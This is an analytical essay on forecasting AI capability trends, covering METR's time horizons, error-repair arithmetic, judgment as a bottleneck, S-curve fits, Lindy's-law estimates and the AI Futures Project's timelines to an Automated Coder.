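The 80% figures are also somewhat doubtful. METR fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers, which can't follow the top and bottom of the success curve separately. An agent that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on short ones. METR calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. It also fits four models of progress to METR's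 data, which match past results equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Real agents also recover from many of their errors. When a program crashes, for example, an agent can read the error message and correct the line. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

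The formula can take account of this. If an agent makes $\varepsilon$ serious errors an hour and repairs a share $c$ of them in time, its failure rate is

$$\lambda = \varepsilon(1 - c)$$

The agent with 99% accuracy per step finished 37% of its 100-step tasks. If it caught nine out of ten of its errors, it would finish 90%, as if its accuracy had risen to 99.9%. Better repair keeps helping as $c$ approaches 1. Raising $c$ from 97% to 98.5% halves the errors that get through and doubles the horizon, just as raising it from zero to 50% does.

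Checks on an agent's work are the best case for treating reliability as a series of fixes. Giving an agent a test suite and telling it to run the tests takes almost no compute and raises $c$ immediately. Having a second copy of the model review the work can raise it further. Each is a one-time change, but models probably get better at using these checks with every generation, so the same test suite would help a better model more.

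The formula also shows how much an agent's horizon depends on having a way to check its work. If an agent makes one serious error an hour and tests help it catch 97% of these errors, its horizon is 23 hours. On work without tests, where it catches only half, its horizon is 1.4 hours. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a post on the software developer's blog emptysqua.re, makes a similar point. It predicts that within five years some models will succeed half the time at month-long tasks that come with an automatic check, perhaps with better scaffolds and prompts rather than much larger models. But much real software work has no such check.

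People fail at long tasks too. Only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on METR's original tasks longer than about a minute. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore argues that AI should not be held to the same success rate at every task length, and that METR's trend probably understates how fast AI is approaching human performance. The number in the title is not meant as a measure of what Claude can do, and the author concedes that such estimates are very sensitive to which humans are used for comparison. Even so, one can infer less from an AI's low success rate on very long tasks, since a skilled person given one attempt might not do much better.

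### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, its horizon must be long but can't be measured precisely. In March, Planned Obsolescence gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis had also begun to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. Correcting it lowered those horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

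The November update from Kinniment and colleagues therefore adds tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

Twenty-seven hours is less than the old estimates suggested. A 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached about 68 hours after nine months. Either the February estimate was too high, which its wide interval allows, or the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones of the same length. Planned Obsolescence's January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of 2026, looked much too low in March but was close to the figure on the new tasks.

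In the November 29 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times made the confidence intervals for the models' horizons 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because the people who finish a task are often the faster ones and their average understates how long a typical professional would take. This correction would raise a 27-hour horizon to 35–40 hours. The doubling time barely changed, so the pace of progress is much better established than the length of the horizons, though ErnestScribbler still needs data from METR to rule out a bias in who attempted the harder tasks.

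### Tasks without a quick check

The 27-hour figure covers only tasks with checkable answers. METR also gave models AI research tasks that call for judgment, where feedback is slow or unclear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR researchers scored the designs, and METR's staff considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

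The same account also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless METR's bar is lower than what its researchers would want to use. Either way, models have clearly improved, but a grade with a few levels can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

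Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, isolated one kind of judgment by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals from a prompt. Experienced researchers scored them, talked through their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident. By the study's estimate, another human researcher would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model was barely distinguishable from a coin toss. (The test measures agreement with experts, who could of course be wrong about which research will pay off.)

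Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. If a typical task takes three hours and the failure rate is constant, a 46% success rate implies a time horizon of about 2.7 hours, a tenth of METR's figure. Success rates also vary widely between kinds of task, as one would expect if the mixture explanation for the low 80% horizons is right.

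In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from such data. Naam calculates that horizons at an 80% success rate, when extrapolated from METR's tests, are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. This is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

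That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam took the 26.7-hour figure from a reconstruction based on Epoch AI's index, and it is about as long as the 50% horizon METR measured in November. If the one-fifth ratio holds, METR's 80% horizon would be about 5 hours, roughly 27 times OpenAI's figure.

Impossible tasks are a second problem, which Naam acknowledges as an objection. METR confirmed that people could complete its original tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done with the data available. If 15% of requests are impossible, and assuming a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon falls by about a quarter and the 80% horizon by almost three quarters. If 20% are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon, however good it is. A large gap would probably remain after both corrections, since the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doesn't depend on the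 80% figures.

### Code that passes its tests

Even in software, AI-written code can pass the tests and still be unacceptable. In a follow-up to its work on time horizons, METR found that maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, would have rejected about half of the AI-written SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and violations of the project's conventions.

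The effect on the time horizon depends on which solutions maintainers reject. If they reject half at every task length, the agent can never succeed more than 50% of the time by their standard. If they accept nearly all solutions to short tasks, and the share they accept falls steadily to half at the agent's horizon, success there drops from 50% to 25%. That is equivalent to doubling the failure rate, so the horizon halves. At the current pace, models would make up that loss in 3.6 months.

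Some of these rejections are easy to prevent. An agent can follow a project's conventions once somebody writes them down and puts them in its context, or once it has a memory of earlier reviews. Rejections over code quality are harder to prevent, because a maintainer is partly predicting which changes the project will need next year, and an agent gets no error message for a design that will make those changes difficult.

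### Whether the gap is widening

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

The early evidence supported a large gap between checkable and open-ended work, but not a growing one. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau. If that pattern had continued, progress on open-ended work would have trailed progress on checkable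 work by a fixed delay.

The pace of progress on checkable tasks has since roughly doubled, but Epoch AI warned that the speed-up may not have reached open-ended tasks. If the horizon on checkable tasks doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon on open-ended tasks doubles every seven, then after a year the first is ten times as long as it was and the second 3.3 times as long, so the ratio between them has tripled. METR's finding that models are getting better at evaluation design is therefore compatible with a widening gap between the two kinds of task.

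As direct evidence that the gap is widening, Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. But four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed as researchers gave agents harder work. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The gap has probably widened since 2025, though nobody has measured open-ended work well enough to say by how much.

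### Judgment as a newly exposed handicap

The constant-failure-rate model can show how poor judgment could hold back progress that it once hardly affected. Suppose a long project can fail through an error of execution, such as a bug, or an error of judgment, such as pursuing an idea that was never going to work. If the two are independent, their rates add up:

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda_{\text{execution}} + \lambda_{\text{judgment}}}$$

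The table starts with 50 fatal errors of execution and 1 of judgment per 100 hours, then reduces only the errors of execution.

| Execution errors per 100 hours | Judgment errors per 100 hours | Time horizon | Share of failures due to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.4 hours | 2% |
| 5 | 1 | 12 hours | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46 hours | 67% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 66 hours | 95% |

The first tenfold cut in execution errors makes the horizon more than eight times longer. The third lengthens it by less than half, and no further cut can take it beyond 69 hours. The rate of judgment errors hasn't changed, but they have gone from causing a negligible share of failures to causing almost all of them. Halving them now nearly doubles the horizon, though it would have made almost no difference at the start. This is what supporters of the recurring view mean by a newly exposed handicap.

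METR's time horizon might not reflect this change. The person who writes a checkable task has already decided what is worth building and what counts as success, so the agent can't make most errors of judgment. The horizon on such tasks could keep doubling every 3.6 months while projects that an agent has to direct itself stayed near the limit.

For now, people supply much of the judgment that agents lack. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Their supervision is a kind of scaffold, but it makes the agents' output depend on how much time the supervisors have.

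Whether judgment counts as a handicap depends on what it takes to improve it. If training on a few hundred expert decisions raised a model's score on *TASTE* from 60% to 77%, the model would already have had most of the ability, and the training would be a fix in the sense used here. If scores rise only as base models improve, better judgment is part of the background trend. If improvement takes years of RL on projects whose results arrive months later, that training would be a new and expensive scaling input. The one year of progress on evaluation design can't be attributed to a particular fix, which is weak evidence for gradual improvement.

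## What each view implies for extrapolating capability trends

A line fitted to the performance of each year's best AI models already includes the gains from past unhobbling, because developers had applied their fixes before anyone tested the models. Adding an allowance for future fixes to that line counts them twice. Anyone who extends the line without an allowance is still assuming that fixes will keep arriving at their old rate.

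Suppose again that compute and algorithmic efficiency add 1 OOM a year and that fixes add 0.5. Extending this combined trend of 1.5 OOMs a year for four years gives a gain of 6 OOMs. A forecaster who adds another 2 for future unhobbling gets 8, which would require fixes to contribute at twice their past rate. If the stock of fixes is already exhausted, the gain is only 4. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, although both start from the same history.

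Aschenbrenner's sum mostly avoids counting unhobbling twice, because effective compute excludes it. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index already include gains from unhobbling, since both measure finished models. Someone who expects continual learning to arrive in 2027 should therefore raise a forecast based on either measure only if continual learning would add more than an average year's unhobbling.

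If unhobbling is a one-time stock of gains or a new scaling input, the capability trend line eventually flattens toward the background rate, but if new fixes keep coming, it keeps its slope for as long as compute and efficiency keep growing.

### A forecast made of S-curves

The most explicit attempt to build a slowdown into the trend comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a position paper from the University of Pennsylvania. They treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the base model can do:

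$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon of a model released on date $d$, $b$ is base capability, and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. The two $\gamma$s set the scale. Both $b$ and $r$ follow S-curves, so each grows exponentially at first, slows after an inflection point, and then plateaus.

They prove a theorem about a simpler version, the product of $k$ identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, all the curves are growing and the product grows exponentially. Each time a curve flattens, the product loses one source of growth. With four curves, the growth rate falls in stages from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0. A series of technologies that each level off can therefore look like one long exponential until the last one flattens.

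The disagreement about unhobbling can be described using a model of capability growth that multiplies S-curves together. Each curve is a finite stock of gains, and on the recurring view new curves keep being added. Ge and colleagues argue that METR's exponential relies on an unstated assumption that more breakthroughs will come, though they don't claim that breakthroughs will stop.

The theorem fits the history less well than the full model. On a logarithmic scale, growth in a product of S-curves can only slow down, because the growth rate of every factor only falls. But Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up on that scale when reasoning models appeared. The full model can reproduce a speed-up because reasoning contributes nothing until an AI model has it.

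Ge and colleagues fitted the full model to METR's results for 15 record-setting language models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They estimated that base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They also fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons, which put the inflection point in June 2025. They describe these results as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a rigorous forecast.

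### Why the S-curves fitted so well

The paper compares the curves by mean squared error, and the S-curves have the lower error. However, not all of the curves were fitted by minimizing that error.

| Curve | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared error in the horizon | 27 |
| Product of two S-curves | Likelihood of the successes and failures on tasks | 204 |
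| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 |
| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | Likelihood of the successes and failures on tasks | 512 |
| Product of two exponentials | Likelihood of the successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 |

The single S-curve beats METR's line on the quantity that the S-curve was fitted to minimize, while METR's line was fitted to minimize something else. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, that they measured every error on the data they had used for fitting, and that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's.

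Measuring errors in raw time also gives the newest models almost all the influence. If a curve is 20% off, the squared error is 0.16 for a model with a two-minute horizon and 1,024 for one with a 160-minute horizon, which is 6,400 times as much. With logarithms, the two errors would count equally. So the single S-curve, which has three adjustable numbers, depends mainly on the five models from 2025. Any five points that rise in roughly a straight line will look like the middle of an S, which is nearly straight.

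There is a deeper difficulty with locating an inflection point that hasn't happened yet. Well before it, an S-curve is practically an exponential:

$$\gamma\,\sigma\big(\delta(d - d_0)\big) \approx \gamma e^{-\delta d_0}\, e^{\delta d}$$

Early data can determine the growth rate $\delta$ and the combination $\gamma e^{-\delta d_0}$, but not the ceiling $\gamma$ and the inflection date $d_0$ separately. If the horizon doubles every seven months, raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the inflection point 23 months later gives almost the same early curve. The last model in the data came out more than six months before the estimated inflection point for reasoning, so the estimated date depended on a slight bend in a handful of points.

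Epoch AI's comparison was better designed because it tested curves on data not used to fit them. But none of its eight curves was an S-curve, so neither study tested S-curves fairly.

### How the forecast has fared

An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, which came out two months after the single S-curve's inflection point, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so that curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. The first new model, Claude Opus 4.6, exceeded that ceiling. It came out on February 5, 2026, the date on the preprint, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a wide confidence interval that started at 5.3 hours.

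The two-part model needs a separate test because it allowed rapid growth until the summer. If reasoning had made half of its eventual contribution by June 2026, horizons could roughly double after that. Extending METR's seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 6 hours in June, which suggests a plateau around 12 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and found that they were still doubling every 3.6 months.

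METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. According to Newsroom America, the lengths of the new long tasks are estimates. The change could hide a plateau only if the new tasks were easier for AI than old ones of the same length, but the November figure was lower than the old tasks had suggested. Epoch AI's index, which doesn't depend on METR's tasks, shows no plateau either. The record score on that index rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, about twice the usual pace, during the months when progress was forecast to start flattening.

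So the date was wrong, but the idea behind it is harder to test because the forecast applies only if no new breakthrough comes. A defender could say that AI help with research, or some unpublished improvement in RL, was the breakthrough. That defense would be stronger if the paper had specified beforehand what would count as one.

### Where the index stands against its old trend

Epoch AI calculates that the frontier of its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Its published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the progress came from the initial jump and how much from faster growth afterward.

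Extending the trend line for record-setting models without reasoning to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Of that 28-point difference, about 5 points come from the jump when reasoning models appeared and 17 from the steeper slope since then. The other 6 are Fable 5.2's lead over the steeper line, which had predicted about 168. A forecaster who extended the earlier line in 2024 and correctly allowed for the jump from reasoning would still have predicted a score about 23 points too low.

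Six points is about five months of progress at the recent rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, agree that the score is above the earlier trend, but warn that it is "just one data point". The score is also less precise than it looks. Epoch AI recently changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. GPT-6 Astra's published score has gone from 166 to 169, a change half the size of Fable 5.2's lead.

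The average across benchmarks also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a math version of the index and 164 on a software engineering version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software engineering version, despite being behind GPT-6 Astra overall.

### Guessing how long a trend will last

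In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes fun of the Wharton forecast and responds to people who dismiss exponential trends by saying that exponentials become S-curves. He accepts that they do, but argues that it is hard to know when. UN demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake with the growth of solar power.

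Alexander also describes a trend that did plateau. The airspeed record rose through a series of S-curves, as each new generation of engine, from propellers to ramjets, took over when the last reached its limits. The record then stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. Engineers and economists who understood the engines and the budgets could have predicted the plateau.

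For a trend whose causes nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. The share of that life already past is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend has lasted $T$ years, the chance that it changes within the next $t$ years is

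$$P = \frac{t}{T + t}$$

Setting $t = T$ gives a probability of one half, so the median remaining life equals the current age. Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes $T$ seven years and gives a 22% chance of a change within two years.

The result depends heavily on the starting point used to measure how long the trend has lasted. Alexander's rule uses the time since the trend last changed shape, and the trend has changed since 2019. The table gives the result for three starting points.

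| Last change in the trend | Years since | Chance of another change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 2.2 | 48% |
| Faster progress at Anthropic, after October 2025 | 1.1 | 65% |

The middle row seems the most defensible, because Epoch AI found the break in several measures, while the last row relies on a single company. Using the middle row, Alexander's own rule gives about even odds that the current trend will change shape by the end of 2028. The change could be a slowdown or an acceleration, because the formula doesn't predict the direction. Both recent changes were accelerations.

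The rule is also meant for cases of complete ignorance, and forecasters do know some things about AI. They know roughly how fast data centers are growing, and that developers can't raise RL's share of training compute above 100%. Alexander agrees that a good causal model beats the rule. He mainly objects to people who predict a plateau without using either the rule or a causal model, and that objection holds up well.

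### Whether a new paradigm would cause a delay

Some skeptics think language models can't reach human-level intelligence without a new paradigm, and conclude that such intelligence must be far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* questions whether needing a new paradigm implies a long wait. Transformer-based language models are nine years old, so Lindy's law gives a median of nine more years until an advance of the same size, and a 25% chance of one within a third of that time, or three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five.

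Alexander also expects scaling would resume from where it had stopped. Developers would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, then train the best one on chips they already owned. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went into building up compute. He admits that each paradigm might be harder to find than the last, but thinks growth in the number of researchers roughly offsets this and that AIs doing research will more than offset it.

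The same calculation gives a crude estimate for unhobbling. The last two items on Alexander's list of landmark discoveries are RLHF and chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, both of them unhobbling fixes. If reasoning is two years old, the median wait for something equally important is another two years, with a 25% chance of seeing it within eight months. Proponents of the recurring view rarely give a number, so this is a usable starting point. But the estimate depends on what the list includes. Leaving out RLHF or adding coding agents would change how often large fixes seem to arrive.

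The evidence for a quick handover from one source of progress to the next is mixed. The arrival of reasoning models fits the idea well, since the index never stalled even though OpenAI reportedly kept the same base model for 18 months. The lack of continual learning is evidence against it, because developers have known about this handicap since at least 2024, have many proposals for fixing it and own more chips than ever, yet demanding users still complain about it. Alexander could plausibly reply that developers feel little pressure to fix it while ordinary scaling works, but then the claim about a few confused months remains untested.

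### One parameter and twenty-two years

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has a model of AI progress that depends heavily on the assumption about future fixes. The original version forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It tied this milestone to METR's time horizon, with a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. Thomas Kwa of METR has pointed out that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast from 2028 to 2050. A member of the group replied that a plain exponential gave 2035 on their own settings, and that the date could be arbitrarily late if each doubling was harder than the last.

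A simplified calculation shows why the parameter matters so much. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes $d$ times as long as the last. Then $n$ doublings take

$$3.6 \times \frac{1 - d^{\,n}}{1 - d} \text{ months}$$

or simply $3.6n$ months if $d = 1$. Ten doublings would turn a 27-hour horizon into about 14 working years.

| Each doubling takes | Time for two doublings | Time for ten doublings |
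|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 6.8 months | 2 years |
| The same time | 7.2 months | 3 years |
| 10% more time | 7.6 months | 4.8 years |
| 20% more time | 7.9 months | 7.8 years |

In the first row, the horizon becomes infinite after exactly three years. An infinite horizon is conceivable, since an AI that could do everything a person can would not fail at any task length. After two doublings, the first and third rows differ by only about three weeks, too little for METR's measurements to detect. A dwindling stock of fixes would push $d$ above 1, and a supply that grows with capability would lower it, so choosing between the two views in effect means choosing a row.

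The group has since looked for a less sensitive method. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the time horizon a weak anchor, partly because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version of their method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

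Better-behaved forecasts can still be imprecise. If the uplift was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound based on a METR study, the same formula gives spring 2030. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time nearer 3.6 months, which gives late 2027. People using the same model can also reach very different full forecasts, which combine several methods.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
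|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in April. The early dates in the table are fairly close together, and most of the disagreement is about how long progress could take if something goes wrong.

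### The November forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) substantially changed their forecasts after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI's contribution to the speed-up makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that figure by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%.

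The group reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extrapolating research taste, meaning the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Among runs of the group's full model, those that matched the 1.7 figure had a median of February 2027.

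This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it rests on one assessment of one company. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the overall speed-up were only 1.3. AI's share would then be at most 1.3, and there would be much less for the August model to explain. The group published quickly and calls its analysis of where the model went wrong "highly preliminary". It says errors are possible but unlikely to change the main conclusions.

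All the simple extrapolations also assume that the supply of improvements will last at least another year or so. This may well be right, since METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the near term. But extending a linear trend in research taste would not predict that the next improvements will be much harder, just as fitting two S-curves did not predict a faster year.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

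On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end, but she predicted 24 because progress had perhaps sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess, published in Planned Obsolescence in March, was more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

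The 27 hours that METR reported in November fall inside her January range and far below her March guess. The result is not a fair test of the March guess, because that guess was about the old kind of task, and she had doubted that METR could keep making hard enough tasks of that kind. Still, she changed her forecast by a factor of four after one noisy result, and the next measurement was most of the way back to her original estimate.

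Others expected faster progress than actually occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments that a large increase in RL would bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and eight-hour horizons came about six months later. The doubling time in 2025 was about 135 days, compared with 185 the year before and 210 historically, so progress sped up but without the very large jump those arguments implied. RL was a new input with room to grow, but its effects took longer to appear than expected.

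### Making a forecast that can be checked

Before extrapolating, a forecaster has to decide whether the latest result is noise, a one-time jump, or the start of a steeper trend. Fable 5.2, for example, is 6 points above the index's trend. If that lead is noise, the old trend line gives 182 for November 2027. If it was a one-time jump, the line moves up and gives 188. If the pace between June and November continues, the index reaches about 201. One model is too little evidence to tell which is right. Several releases that stay above the old line without drifting further from it would favor the jump.

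The table starts from METR's 27 hours in November 2026 and gives the time horizon under four assumptions about the supply of fixes. The second row uses Aschenbrenner's guess that unhobbling accounts for a third of all progress.

| Assumption | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The doubling time returns to seven months | 89 hours | 290 hours |
| Fixes stop, so the pace falls by a third | 130 hours | 590 hours |
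| The current pace continues | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

The highest figure in the table is about four times the lowest after one year and more than a hundred times the lowest after two. A single number for 2028 therefore depends mostly on which row the forecaster believes. A jump like the one that came with reasoning models, about 5 points on the index or one doubling of the horizon, would double every figure in the table but not change the pace of growth. Anyone who adds such a jump to the third row should explain why it isn't among the fixes that row already assumes.

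The second and third rows also assume continued growth in compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If this growth slows further, the recurring view implies that gains from fixes will slow too.

All these figures apply to software tasks with checkable answers. Even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's tests on real work, so a forecast for another kind of work needs its own starting point and doubling time. If horizons for visual computer use are 50 times shorter than for software and double just as fast, they will reach 27 hours about 20 months after software horizons do. If they double every seven months, the delay is more than three years. Nobody yet has a doubling time for work such as choosing a research direction.
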